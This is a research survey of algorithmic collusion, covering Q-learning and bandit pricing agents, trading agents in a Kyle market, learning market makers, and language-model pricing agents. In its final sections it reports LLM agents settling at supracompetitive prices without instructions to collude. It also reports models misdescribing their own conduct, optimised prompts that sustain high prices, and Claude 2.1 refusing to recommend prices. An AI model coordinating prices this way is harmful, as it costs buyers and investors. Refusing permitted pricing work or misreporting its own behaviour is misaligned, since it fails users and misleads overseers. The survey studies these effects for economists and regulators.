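The simplest possible explanation for high prices learned by error is too little exploration. *Learning to Charge More* attributes this explanation to Abada and Lambin (2023). As the agents try random prices less often, they spend nearly all their time near the prices they have begun to favour. Most of the values in an agent's Q-table stay where they started, or rest on a few early visits when the rival was still choosing at random. The agent then never tries the profitable deviation, so it never corrects the estimate that makes that deviation look unattractive.

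If this is right, coordination should weaken when the same amount of exploration is spread over more prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. If both firms charge a price at 0.24 on this index, their profit index is about 0.37. Calvano and colleagues reported a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, but they trained their agents until the strategies settled, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods.

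A Q-learning agent also learns only from the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested agents that calculate what every other price would have earned after each period and update all their estimates together. An agent that has just charged a high price immediately learns that a slightly lower one would have earned more. With agents that maximized only current profit, this change brought prices down to the competitive level. However, the agents need enough information about demand to calculate profits they never earned.

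Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found in *Algorithmic Collusion* that bandit algorithms that ignore the rival's price can also end at high prices. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) explain why in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*. Both firms ran the same bandit, which made no random choices, in a market without random noise, and from the third round on they always charged the same price.

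Each agent therefore observed only what a price earns when the rival matches it. In the two-firm pricing game, a matched price of 1.925 earns 0.337 and a matched price of 1.473 earns 0.223, so both agents would estimate the monopoly price to be the most profitable. Neither would observe the 0.412 it could earn by undercutting while the other held its price. Bandits that randomise their choices can stop the two prices from moving together, and Bichler and colleagues proved that one class of them converges to the competitive price.

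Agents can make the same mistake together even when they experiment randomly and independently. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learning agents with no memory in a two-action game. Harrington's example has the same structure, so its payoffs can illustrate the process. Each firm earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 1.

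While both agents charge the high price, each estimates its value at about 3. Eventually, one tries the low price, earns 4 and switches. The other then earns only 1 from the high price, so it soon switches too. Both now earn 2, and their estimates for the low price fall towards 2. They seldom charge the high price, so their estimates for it barely change and still mostly reflect the time when both charged it. Once the estimate for the low price falls below the estimate for the high price, both agents return to the high price and the cycle repeats.

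Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents cooperate most of the time, although neither can remember a price cut and so cannot punish one. The cycle depends on the agents' estimates for rarely used prices going out of date. It disappears if the agents update all their estimates at the same speed, for example by calculating the profit from every price.

### Estimating demand without the rival's price

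Baek and colleagues argue that many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. Like the revenue-management programs mentioned earlier, this method leaves competitors out of its demand estimates. A firm fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that looks most profitable, adds the result to its data and repeats the process.

A small example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that two firms have no costs and that each firm's sales are

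sales = 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price

The competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. One firm has tried prices of 4 and 5 and draws a straight line through the two results. The line depends on what the rival was doing at the time.

| Rival's behaviour | Sales at 4 | Sales at 5 | Fitted demand | Price that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stayed at 4 | 8 | 6 | 16 − 2 × price | 4 |
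| Rival also moved from 4 to 5 | 8 | 7 | 12 − price | 6 |

In the second case, the rival's price rise sent some customers back to the firm, which offset half of the sales it would otherwise have lost. The firm concludes that buyers care less about its price than they really do, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias, and it moves to the monopoly price. The effect is smaller when the two prices are less closely linked. If the rival's price typically moves half as far as the firm's own, each firm thinks that a price rise of 1 loses it 1.5 sales, and the two firms settle at 4.8.

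The firms' prices can become linked even when, as Baek and colleagues assume, both firms begin by charging random prices independently of each other. Suppose that both experiment around 3. Each firm then correctly estimates from its data that it should charge about 3.75, so both raise their prices at the same time. Because the prices rose together, demand looks less sensitive to price in both firms' data, and both raise their prices again. Baek and colleagues prove that the link then persists as the data accumulate.

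Final prices depend on the prices the firms experimented with. Suppose both firms experiment with small variations around the same average price and then continue for long enough. If that average was below the competitive price, they reach the monopoly price. If it was between the competitive and monopoly prices, they stay at the average. In the example, experiments around 3 lead to a price of 6, and experiments around 5 lead to a price of 5.

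These proofs assume a simple market with identical firms, but the effect also appeared quickly in simulations that used demand estimates from the Greater Boston rental market. According to Baek and colleagues, other studies find that firms avoid this error and reach the competitive price if they never stop making small, independent price changes, even after prices seem to have settled.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

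Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that high prices can result from poor learning, which they call spurious collusion. They call collusion "genuine" when the threat of retaliation sustains high prices. They defend the 2020 result as genuine because the agents explored at random.

To test this, they compared two ways of exploring. Some agents chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. The others never chose at random but started with estimates of what each price would earn that were far too high. Each price they tried earned less than estimated, so they moved on to another. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used this method, called optimistic initialisation. The two firms sold identical products that cost 1 to supply and that buyers valued at 2, so the competitive price was close to 1.

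Among agents without memory, those that explored at random almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost, while those with optimistic starting values ended at much higher prices. When agents could remember last period's prices, those that explored at random charged competitive prices if they gave the future little weight. Their prices rose as they gave the future more weight, until profits exceeded 80% of the monopoly level. Agents with memory and optimistic starting values charged high prices even when they gave the future almost no weight.

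This is the best evidence that the high prices are more than a mistake. If the randomly exploring agents had just learned badly, we would not expect them to learn to compete when they were impatient or had no memory, and fail to do so only when collusion was a possible equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues also point out that agents that calculated the profit from every price still colluded where collusion was possible. Those agents could hardly have overlooked the immediate gain from undercutting.

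The reply has a weaker answer to the evidence on price rises. Calvano and colleagues note that a grim trigger punishes those too, but they admit they are puzzled that agents would learn this by trial and error. Their evidence of punishment again comes from forcing agents to deviate and then returning them to the learned strategy, so it doesn't rule out the longer and more profitable deviations that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later calculated.

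In simpler markets, Q-learning agents sometimes learn strategies that enforce high prices. *Artificial Collusion* reports that, with two permitted prices, both agents ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of 1,000 runs. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds the same strategy among the most successful agents in another simplified market. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a trained Q-learning agent punishes a deviation for one period and then cooperates again.

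Even with two prices, though, 53% of the runs in *Artificial Collusion* ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. Across all runs, both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, far more often than the runs with a punishing equilibrium can explain. The same algorithm with the same settings can therefore produce high prices through either enforcement or error.

In the 15-price game, the agents clearly charge high prices, and an agent that briefly cuts its price clearly loses profit. The agents' patience and memory also matter roughly as the theory of collusion predicts. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that each agent has learned a strategy that would deter a capable rival. Each agent's strategy works mainly with the partner it trained with, and even that partner could profit by deviating more cleverly. A new entrant or a change of algorithm would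 disrupt the agents' coordination, at least until they relearned it.

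## Reinforcement-learning agents that trade in simulation

Traders who collude on private information limit their price impact by buying or selling too little, whereas firms that collude on prices charge too much. Economists often study informed traders with Albert Kyle's 1985 model, and the main simulations of collusion among informed trading agents extend it.

### The Kyle model

The market has three kinds of participant. Informed traders know what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker takes the other side of every trade and sets the price, but it sees only the total of all orders, so it can't tell whether a large purchase comes from people who know something. It therefore raises the price a little for every unit of net buying:

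price = expected value + λ × (informed orders + noise orders)

Here λ is the price impact, which the market maker sets so that the price is its best estimate of the asset's value. If the value and the noise orders each have variance 1, then λ = B/(B² + 1), where B is the informed traders' combined order per unit of surprise in the value.

Suppose two informed traders learn that the asset is worth 1 more than expected. If each buys x, the price rises by 2λx on average and each earns x × (1 − 2λx). When they compete, each takes the other's order as given and buys 1/(3λ). The market maker's rule and the traders' orders are consistent at λ = 0.471, where each trader buys 0.71. In a cartel facing the same price impact, each trader would buy only 1/(4λ), or 0.53.

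| Situation | Own order | Rival's order | Share of the news in the price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71 | 0.71 | 67% | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Cartel | 0.53 | 0.53 | 50% | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| One trader breaks from the cartel | 0.80 | 0.53 | 63% | 0.298 | 0.199 |

Each trader earns 1/(8λ) in a cartel and 1/(9λ) under competition, so the cartel profit is 9/8 of the competitive profit. As in the pricing game, a trader gains by breaking away from the cartel, and its partner then earns less than under competition.

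These figures are calculated with price impact fixed at 0.471. If the market maker adapted to the cartel's smaller orders, it would raise price impact to 0.5, which would cut the cartel's advantage from 12.5% to about 6%.

Even the competing traders stop buying when the price reflects two-thirds of the news, because a larger order would raise the price of everything they buy. Cautious trading is therefore not by itself a sign of collusion, which in this market means trading less on information than competing traders would.

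### Q-learning agents in place of the informed traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, replaces the informed traders with two Q-learning agents. In each period, the agents trade a new asset that expires when the period ends. Both learn its exact value and choose among 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. They remember last period's price and value but never see each other's orders. With 10 possible values and 31 price levels, each agent's table has 46,500 entries, which it updates the same way the pricing agents do.

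The researchers also added investors who ignore news and buy more when the price falls. These represent retail traders who bet on price reversals and institutions that hedge short-term risks. The market maker tries to keep prices accurate and its inventory small. When there are many of these investors, the market maker mostly sets the price at which they will absorb the other orders. In the main simulations, this keeps price impact close to 0.002 however the agents trade, so a cartel of two could earn almost exactly 9/8 of the competitive profit, as in the example above.

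Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and a session ended only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion periods, depending on the experiment.

With very little noise, the average profit index was about 0.75, and the agents earned about 10% more than competing traders would. Profit changes little near the cartel's order, as it does near the monopoly price, so two agents that place equal orders reach an index of 0.75 by moving only halfway from the competitive order to the cartel's.

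The profit index fell and then rose again as the researchers increased the noise. In the 2025 paper, it stays above zero at every noise level. Goldstein (2026) summarises the result slightly differently in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, with collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle". The curve is U-shaped because the agents hold back for different reasons when noise is low and when it is high.

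### Price triggers when noise is low

An agent that can't see its rival's orders may be able to infer them from the price. In a price-trigger strategy, which Green and Porter described in 1984, traders hold back as long as the price moves about as much as restrained trading would cause. If it moves further, they suspect someone has traded too much, and everyone trades competitively for a while.

In the two-trader example, the price rises by 0.50 when both traders hold back and by 0.63 when one stops holding back. But noise orders of typical size move the price by 0.47 on their own, so a price trigger would hardly work in this example. Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers can sustain collusion only if there is little noise and enough investors ignore news. Without those investors, the informed traders have to keep their orders small enough to hide in the noise, and the price carries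 too little information about what any of them did.

The simulated low-noise market meets both conditions easily. Noise orders have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the agents' own orders average roughly 100. The researchers tested for price triggers there in three ways:

- They added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the agents. An order of 0.25% of the agents' average order size drew no response. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all drew about the same burst of aggressive trading in the next period, and a weaker one in the period after. A trigger should produce this pattern, whereas a gradual reaction would grow with the size of the shock.
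- They forced one agent to trade more heavily for a single period. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and both earned less than usual.
- They removed last period's price from the agents' memory, and the profit index fell to zero.

The memory test is the most convincing of the three because it shows that the extra profit depends on the agents' ability to monitor the price.

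The agents don't need to reason about each other to learn this behaviour. While they trade mostly at random, large orders look best. As exploration fades, both agents place large orders and earn little, so their estimates for large orders fall in every situation. Eventually, small orders look better after a moderate price move. When both agents place small orders, the price again moves moderately, so the same situation recurs and the estimates for small orders keep rising. After a big price move, large orders still look best, and this serves as the punishment.

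Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learned strategies are not a full equilibrium. Their numerical tests suggest that no small change of strategy would be profitable, but, as with the pricing agents, longer and better-planned deviations might still be. Evidence on the punishment also conflicts. Tran and Yu found no response to deviations among Q-learning traders at ordinary noise and only a weak one at low noise.

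### Bad luck when noise is high

When noise orders are about as large as the agents' own, an agent can learn little from the price about what the other agent did. The researchers again forced one agent to trade more heavily for a period, and it again gained at its rival's expense, but the rival did not respond. The agents still earned well above the competitive profit. Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to a learning error they call over-pruning bias, in which agents stop using large orders after bad luck.

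The two-trader example can show how one unlucky draw does this. The asset is again worth 1 more than expected, and the other agent buys 0.53. To keep the example simple, suppose that the agent considers only its current profit. It correctly estimates that buying 0.80 earns 0.298 and buying 0.53 earns 0.265, so it buys 0.80. Then, in one period, the noise traders happen to buy 2 units. The price rises by 0.471 × (0.80 + 0.53 + 2), or 1.57, which is far more than the news justifies. The agent loses 0.57 on each unit, or 0.456 in total. With a learning rate of 0.1, its new estimate for the large order is

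0.9 × 0.298 + 0.1 × (−0.456) ≈ 0.223

The agent's estimate for the large order is now 0.223, below its estimate of 0.265 for the smaller order, so it switches to the smaller order. It then gets no new results from the large order to correct the estimate. The error remains until the agent tries the large order at random, or until a run of bad results lowers the smaller order's estimate below 0.223.

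The effect of good luck, by contrast, is temporary. If the noise traders had sold 2 units instead, the estimate for the large order would have jumped to 0.374. The agent would have kept placing that order, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back towards 0.298.

Bad luck can also lead the agent to abandon the smaller order, but this happens less often because the same noise reduces that order's profit by less. In the example, the noise traders' purchase reduces the profit on the large order by 0.75 and would reduce the profit on the small one by 0.50. The agents therefore abandon large orders more often, and each then benefits from the other's smaller orders.

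More exploration may do little to prevent collusion, because in the main simulations random choice alone already leads the agents to try each order size more than a million times. The learning rate is 0.01, so the latest 100 results for an entry make up about 63% of its estimate. By the time an agent stops exploring, its early results therefore have almost no weight in its estimates. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, collusive profits at high noise rose with the learning rate, while the exploration rate had little effect.

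Other results fit the two explanations. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 increased the profit index in the low-noise market, as it should if the prospect of later punishment sustains collusion, but barely changed it in the high-noise market. More noise weakened collusion where it relied on price triggers and strengthened it where it relied on over-pruning.

If agents trade too cautiously by mistake, a trader with a better algorithm could profit. The March 2025 version suggests why this might not happen. The researchers let the agents learn their own learning rates along with their trading strategies, and the agents often settled on less accurate learning, although either could have gained by improving alone. If one trader upgraded, its rivals would have to follow, and all of them would lose the extra profit. This argument works for a closed group of agents that learn together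 for a very long time, but not for a new firm that has no profit in the market to protect yet.

### Who loses, and what happens to prices

Every unit the agents earn comes from someone else in the market. The market maker roughly breaks even, so the losses fall on the other investors. These are average amounts per period:

| Market | Each agent | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
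| Many such investors, noise of 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Many such investors, noise of 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many such investors, noise of 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few such investors, noise of 2 | +0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur without collusion. In the low-noise market, competing agents would each earn about 49, so collusion accounts for only about 5 of the 54.

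Prices also become less accurate. If both agents trade halfway between the competitive order and the cartel's, the price reflects about 58% of the news instead of 67%. Dou and colleagues measure how informative trading is by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of noise orders. In the two-trader example, this ratio falls from 2 under competition to 1.125 under a cartel. They also find that the market becomes less liquid, meaning a given noise order leaves the market maker with a larger position. These effects appear under both mechanisms and shrink as the number of agents approaches nine, the most the researchers tried.

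The cause matters more for preventing the harm. Limiting the agents' memory could stop price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that limiting memory or complexity could worsen over-pruning.

### Whether this is collusion or ordinary caution

Within days of the paper's release as a working paper, Brown (2025) objected to its use of the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, he pointed out that colluding means having a secret agreement, while the paper's own abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. He asked how there could be wrongdoing without intent. On this view, traders who hold back without any agreement are just doing what traders normally do.

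The Kyle model partly supports him, since even competing traders leave a third of the news out of the price. But the competitive benchmark already includes that ordinary caution, and the profit index measures only the agents' profits above that benchmark. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour rather than intent. By their definition, agents collude when they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run by trading differently at the others' expense.

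That definition covers both over-pruning and price triggers, though the researchers concede that Calvano and colleagues might not call over-pruning collusion. Brown's objection is persuasive for over-pruning, because an agent that avoids large orders after past bad luck isn't cooperating with anyone, and calling it collusive adds little to calling it overcautious. The objection is less persuasive for the low-noise agents if they do retaliate when the price moves too far, because ordinary caution doesn't require retaliation.

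Hao Yang, who discussed the paper at a workshop in March 2025, asked whether traders really train their algorithms offline for so long, given that training in a live market is costly. He doubted that there would be enough data, because market conditions vary so much from one episode to the next. He also asked whether we can say that the agents have learned the principles of economic theory, even if their behaviour matches it.

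The long training these agents need is a serious obstacle to learning in a live market. At one period per second during US trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years. At one period per millisecond, they would fit into a single trading day, but 50 billion would still take more than eight years.

In the July 2025 version, the researchers don't reply to Yang by name, but they address most of these points. They accept that learning in a live market is impractical and argue that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets first. An experiment of 1,000 sessions took at most six hours on a cluster with 400 processor cores. As for whether the agents understand what they are doing, the researchers describe the process as pattern recognition, not logical reasoning.

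Goldstein argues that laboratory results should carry over to real markets more easily for algorithms than for people, because algorithms have no awareness of being in an experiment. Even an agent that behaves the same way in both settings may fail in the real market if its rivals or the amount of noise differ from those in training. The pricing agents lost most of their collusion when they faced copies of the same algorithm from other training runs. Trading agents trained separately by different firms could have the same problem.

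### Market makers that learn

Collusion among market makers looks more like collusion among sellers. A market maker quotes an ask price at which it will sell and a lower bid price at which it will buy. The gap between the two prices is the spread, and investors pay more when it is wider. Even competing market makers need some spread, because they lose money to better-informed customers.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 9 or 11, 20% of customers know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. A customer buys with probability 0.6 if the share is worth 11 and 0.4 if it is worth 9. The average value of a share that a customer wants to buy is therefore 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.2, which is the competitive ask. By the same reasoning, the competitive bid is 9.8, so any spread wider than 0.4 includes a markup.

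In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo tested Q-learning market makers on this kind of problem. The agents learned to protect themselves against informed customers and to revise their quotes after each trade, but kept a markup over the competitive price. The markup shrank as more market makers competed and, more surprisingly, tended to be smaller when informed customers were a greater threat. In a 2025 version, Colliard and colleagues also report that spreads respond more to a rise in the cost of dealing with informed customers than to a fall.

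Colliard explains in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* that noisy results make it hard for the agents to tell whether a price cut is profitable, and that the agents stop exploring too soon. This is close to over-pruning and does not require agents to punish each other's price cuts.

The same kind of error can be extreme. In *Algorithmic Market Making*, Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks (2025) found that market makers using a version of Q-learning that updates only the quotes they have just used end up at prices where they can never lose. In their example, the ask is at least 11 and the bid at most 9, a spread five times the competitive one. Informed customers then have no reason to trade, and the others trade only because the model assumes that they accept any price. The researchers conclude that this version of Q-learning can't be used for market making. It would therefore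 be wrong to treat its wide spreads as a forecast of what real firms would charge.

Wide spreads can also arise without Q-tables. In *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, Cont and Xiong (2023) used deep reinforcement learning for dealers that adjust their quotes independently. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium and with the outcomes that are best for the dealers jointly. Spreads could settle above the competitive level even though the dealers shared no information.

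Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, found that a large tick size, the smallest step by which a quote can change, obstructs competition between learning market makers. Suppose, for example, that two market makers split the customers equally when their quotes match, and that both charge two ticks above cost. Undercutting by one tick would double a market maker's customers but halve its markup, so it would gain nothing. The two-tick markup can therefore last without any threat of punishment, and it is smaller when the tick is smaller.

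### What the simulated markets leave out

In the market that Dou and colleagues simulate, each asset lasts for one period, so an agent can't buy now and sell later at a higher price. A follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), removes this limit and describes agents that plan ahead in a market where some investors buy because the price has been rising. With enough of this trend-following, the agents learn to buy together, push the price above the asset's value and then sell to the trend-followers. They do this without communicating, although each has an incentive to sell early once the bubble is large. Their trading destabilizes the market as well as making prices inaccurate.

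The 2025 paper simplifies the market in other ways. Its informed agents know the asset's value exactly, whereas real traders have conflicting and often mistaken forecasts. Both agents start with the same kind of algorithm, and no new competitor arrives after they have learned to hold back. Each submits one order per period and faces no trading fees or capital limits. The amount of noise stays constant for millions of periods, while in a real market it can change within an hour, which would make it harder to learn where to set a price trigger.

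The choice of algorithm is another limitation. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) notes that most research on reinforcement learning in economics and finance uses Q-learning with tables. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that trading firms may use other methods, present their study as a proof of concept, and call for simulations with deep learning and with markets estimated from real data. Until researchers run those simulations, a profit index of 0.75 is evidence that learning traders can end up holding back, but not an estimate of how much they do so in real markets.

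## Language models that set prices in a repeated duopoly

Language-model agents don't need the long training that makes Q-learning impractical in most real markets. Fish and colleagues had two of them play the same pricing game for 300 periods, which would take less than two weeks if firms changed prices hourly. The agents reached supracompetitive prices, and how high the prices went depended on a sentence or two at the end of their instructions.

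The main runs used GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the results no longer show how current models behave. The March 2026 version of the paper adds a repeat with a newer model.

### One period of the experiment

A sample prompt for period 10 gives the firm's unit cost as $1 and the price ceiling as a statement that no customer would pay more than $4.51.

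Next are the notes the agent wrote in period 9. It planned to stay $0.25 to $0.50 below the competitor for a few rounds and see how customers responded. The last part is the market history. In period 1, the firm charged 1.50 while its rival charged 3.75, so it sold 88 units and earned 44. By period 8, both firms were charging 1.85 and each earned 33.35, about 99% of what it would earn at the monopoly price. (Fish and colleagues multiply demand by 100, so the monopoly profit is 33.75 instead of 0.3375.)

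Once both agents have updated their notes and set a price, the program calculates each firm's sales and starts the next period. The history covers only the last 100 periods, so an agent loses older results unless it has copied them into its notes.

The agents don't know the demand formula. They also don't know that their rival is a program, or that it runs the same model. They can't exchange messages, so each learns about its rival only from the rival's prices.

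A GPT-4 agent selling without a competitor settled at the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes between periods, but in only 6 of 12 when the program erased them. Fish and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models to find the monopoly price in an earlier test of this kind. Two of the three runs with Claude 2.1 ended early because the model refused to recommend prices.

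### Two endings to the same instruction

Every prompt began by telling the agent that its top priority was "to set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". Two different endings followed:

- The first told the agent to explore many strategies but to avoid actions that "undermine profitability".
- The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, and told the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident.

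Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each ending, giving both agents the same one. They divided the runs equally among three currency scales, with unit costs of 1, 3.2 and 10. The scale doesn't affect the economics, but a language model might treat a price of $20 differently from one of $2.

Over the last 50 periods, both endings produced prices and profits above competitive levels. With the second ending, the average price was 1.69 after adjusting for the currency scale, the price index was 0.48, and the profit index was 0.55. With the first ending, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

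Only the second ending mentions that lower prices sell more, but this doesn't explain the price difference, because agents with the first ending knew it too. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor typically increases sales, agents with either ending answered yes all 20 times. The endings differ in several other ways, and we can't tell from the experiment which phrase raised or lowered the price.

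### Why this troubles rules about instructions

Neither prompt ending contains an instruction to collude, match the rival or avoid a price war. A rule against such instructions would therefore allow both, although buyers pay much more under one of them. A merchant who asked the model directly would get no warning either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

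The effect of an instruction is also hard to predict from its wording. At Harrington's suggestion, Fish and colleagues added a statement to the second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This should make collusion harder to sustain, but in 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The added statement is a weak test of patience, because it is consistent with any discount factor below 1, and the monopoly price is sustainable in this game at any factor above about 0.39.

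Telling agents not to collude can even raise prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tests of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same pricing game, with 20 runs for each instruction and averages over all 300 periods:

| Instruction | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with a warning that someone monitors the agent's behaviour | 1.62 | 0.28 |
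| Maximise profit and collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |

When told to avoid collusion, the agents charged more but earned less, so both buyers and sellers were worse off. An investigator who looked only at profits would conclude that the instruction had worked. Similar instructions steered GPT-5.4 away from collusion more effectively, so the failure may come mostly from the small model's poor pricing.

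The data in the prompt also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, began with agents much like those of Fish and colleagues, which again charged close to the monopoly price. They then varied the set-up and ran each version five times. Hiding the rival's price cut the price index roughly in half, and so did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. Shortening the history without summarising it had no such effect.

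The index fell to 0.13 when the agents had neither the rival's prices nor a full history and chose probabilities for different prices only once every 50 periods. A regulator who read only the instructions would miss all these differences. Bichler and colleagues also warn that hiding rivals' prices may not lower prices when the competing agents differ in kind.

### Planting a note about price wars

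The agents' plans suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the first ending.

Fish and colleagues tested whether such notes affect prices or merely accompany them, using a method they call implantation. They chose three sentences from the agents' own plans, such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They then rewound each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with one of these sentences, erased its insights and had it choose a price again.

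Three sentences, 42 runs, two agents per run and 12 periods (the 2nd to the 13th) gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals. The new prices were higher by 0.039 on average, a little over 4% of the monopoly markup of 0.925. Fish and colleagues round this share to 5%. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the second ending and 0.020 for agents with the first, perhaps because the first ending already made them wary of price wars.

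The content of the notes affects the price. Erasing the agent's insights could have changed its price whatever the new sentence was, but a second experiment suggests this is unlikely to explain the whole result. Fish and colleagues again erased the insights in the same runs and periods, but planted four sentences about undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038.

The average increase is small, though, at less than a tenth of the 0.452 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Fish and colleagues also measured only the next price, early in each run. Their experiment shows that worry about price wars can raise a price, but not that it explains most of the difference between competitive prices and those at the end of the runs.

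### How agents respond to the rival's last price

Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of reward and punishment in the prices themselves. Using periods 101 to 300, they estimated the equation

price = the firm's base level in that run + a × its own last price + b × the rival's last price

With the first ending, a was 0.484 and b was 0.103. With the second, a was 0.280 and b was 0.022, only marginally distinguishable from zero. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent with the first ending therefore charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and about half of that reduction carried over to the period after. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes low ones, and does so more strongly with the first ending.

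These responses are too small to establish punishment. Even if the rival's cut lasted, the agent's response would build up to only about 0.20 for each unit of the cut (0.103/(1 − 0.484)). That is below Tran and Yu's baseline of 0.29 to 0.44 for a firm that isn't punishing anyone. The regression also uses price changes that the agents chose themselves, so it can't show how they would respond to an unexpected cut. In later tests that forced such a deviation, most language-model agents did not punish it.

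### Noise, unequal products and auctions

Prices stayed supracompetitive when Fish and colleagues varied demand at random and told the agents that market conditions were changing, and they were again higher with the first ending. The noise was mild, changing sales by about 1% at the competitive price and by 5% or 6% at the monopoly price. Both firms also charged supracompetitive prices when one sold a better product, with a quality of 2.75 instead of 2. That experiment had only 12 runs per ending, so it gave weak evidence that the first ending still led to higher prices.

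Bichler and colleagues tested a market in which the products were identical and the cheaper firm took every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Prices were lower than when the products differed, but agents like those of Fish and colleagues still kept them high enough that buyers received only 15% of the total gains from trade.

The wording of the prompt mattered in auctions as well. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly in first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both, where competing bidders should earn almost nothing. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean higher profits when the agent wins, and the other a reminder that higher bids win more often. With the first prompt, each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, the same as if both always bid 77% of the value. With the second, each earned 0.6%. Even with the first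 prompt, the agents bid well above the 24% of the value that Q-learning agents reached in the same kind of auction.

### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. They used only the first ending, again for 21 runs. The average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70, but the average profit index was only 0.43. Two firms that always charged 1.79 would have a profit index of 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between firms, periods or runs. GPT-5.2 still charged supracompetitive prices, but it was less successful than GPT-4 at turning them into profit. The repeat doesn't show whether the second ending would have lowered its prices.

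*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested both endings with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first ending again led to clearly higher prices than the second, but prices were lower overall than with GPT-4. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first ending and in 29% with the second. With the second ending, the average price was below the competitive level. The finding that both endings lead to supracompetitive prices therefore doesn't hold for every model.

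Garra's regression results changed too, with agents responding more to the rival's last price under the second ending (0.165) than under the first (0.077), the reverse of the GPT-4 result. Higher prices and stronger responses therefore don't always go together, which is another reason not to treat the regression as evidence of punishment.

The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compares markets in which both firms use the same model, with 20 runs per model. The average profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT agents charged 2.62 on average, which was above the monopoly price, and earned less than they would have under competition.

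About half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price and half well above it. The agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's own description of its behavior.

### Prompts optimised for profit

The experiments so far used prompts that people wrote. Firms may instead let software improve their prompts. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with GPT-5.2. Two agents played in four markets for 30 periods each. A language model then read the records and revised the strategic advice that both agents received. After three rounds of revision, Tian tried the final advice in four new markets.

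The revising model had to keep its advice general, without specific prices or secret signals. Over the three rounds, it came to recommend setting prices relative to the competitor's, raising them when the competitor does, and avoiding both identical prices and the highest price in the market. It also advised agents to stop experimenting after a couple of poor results. A manager could easily read this as ordinary business advice, but if both firms follow it, neither has much reason to start a price war.

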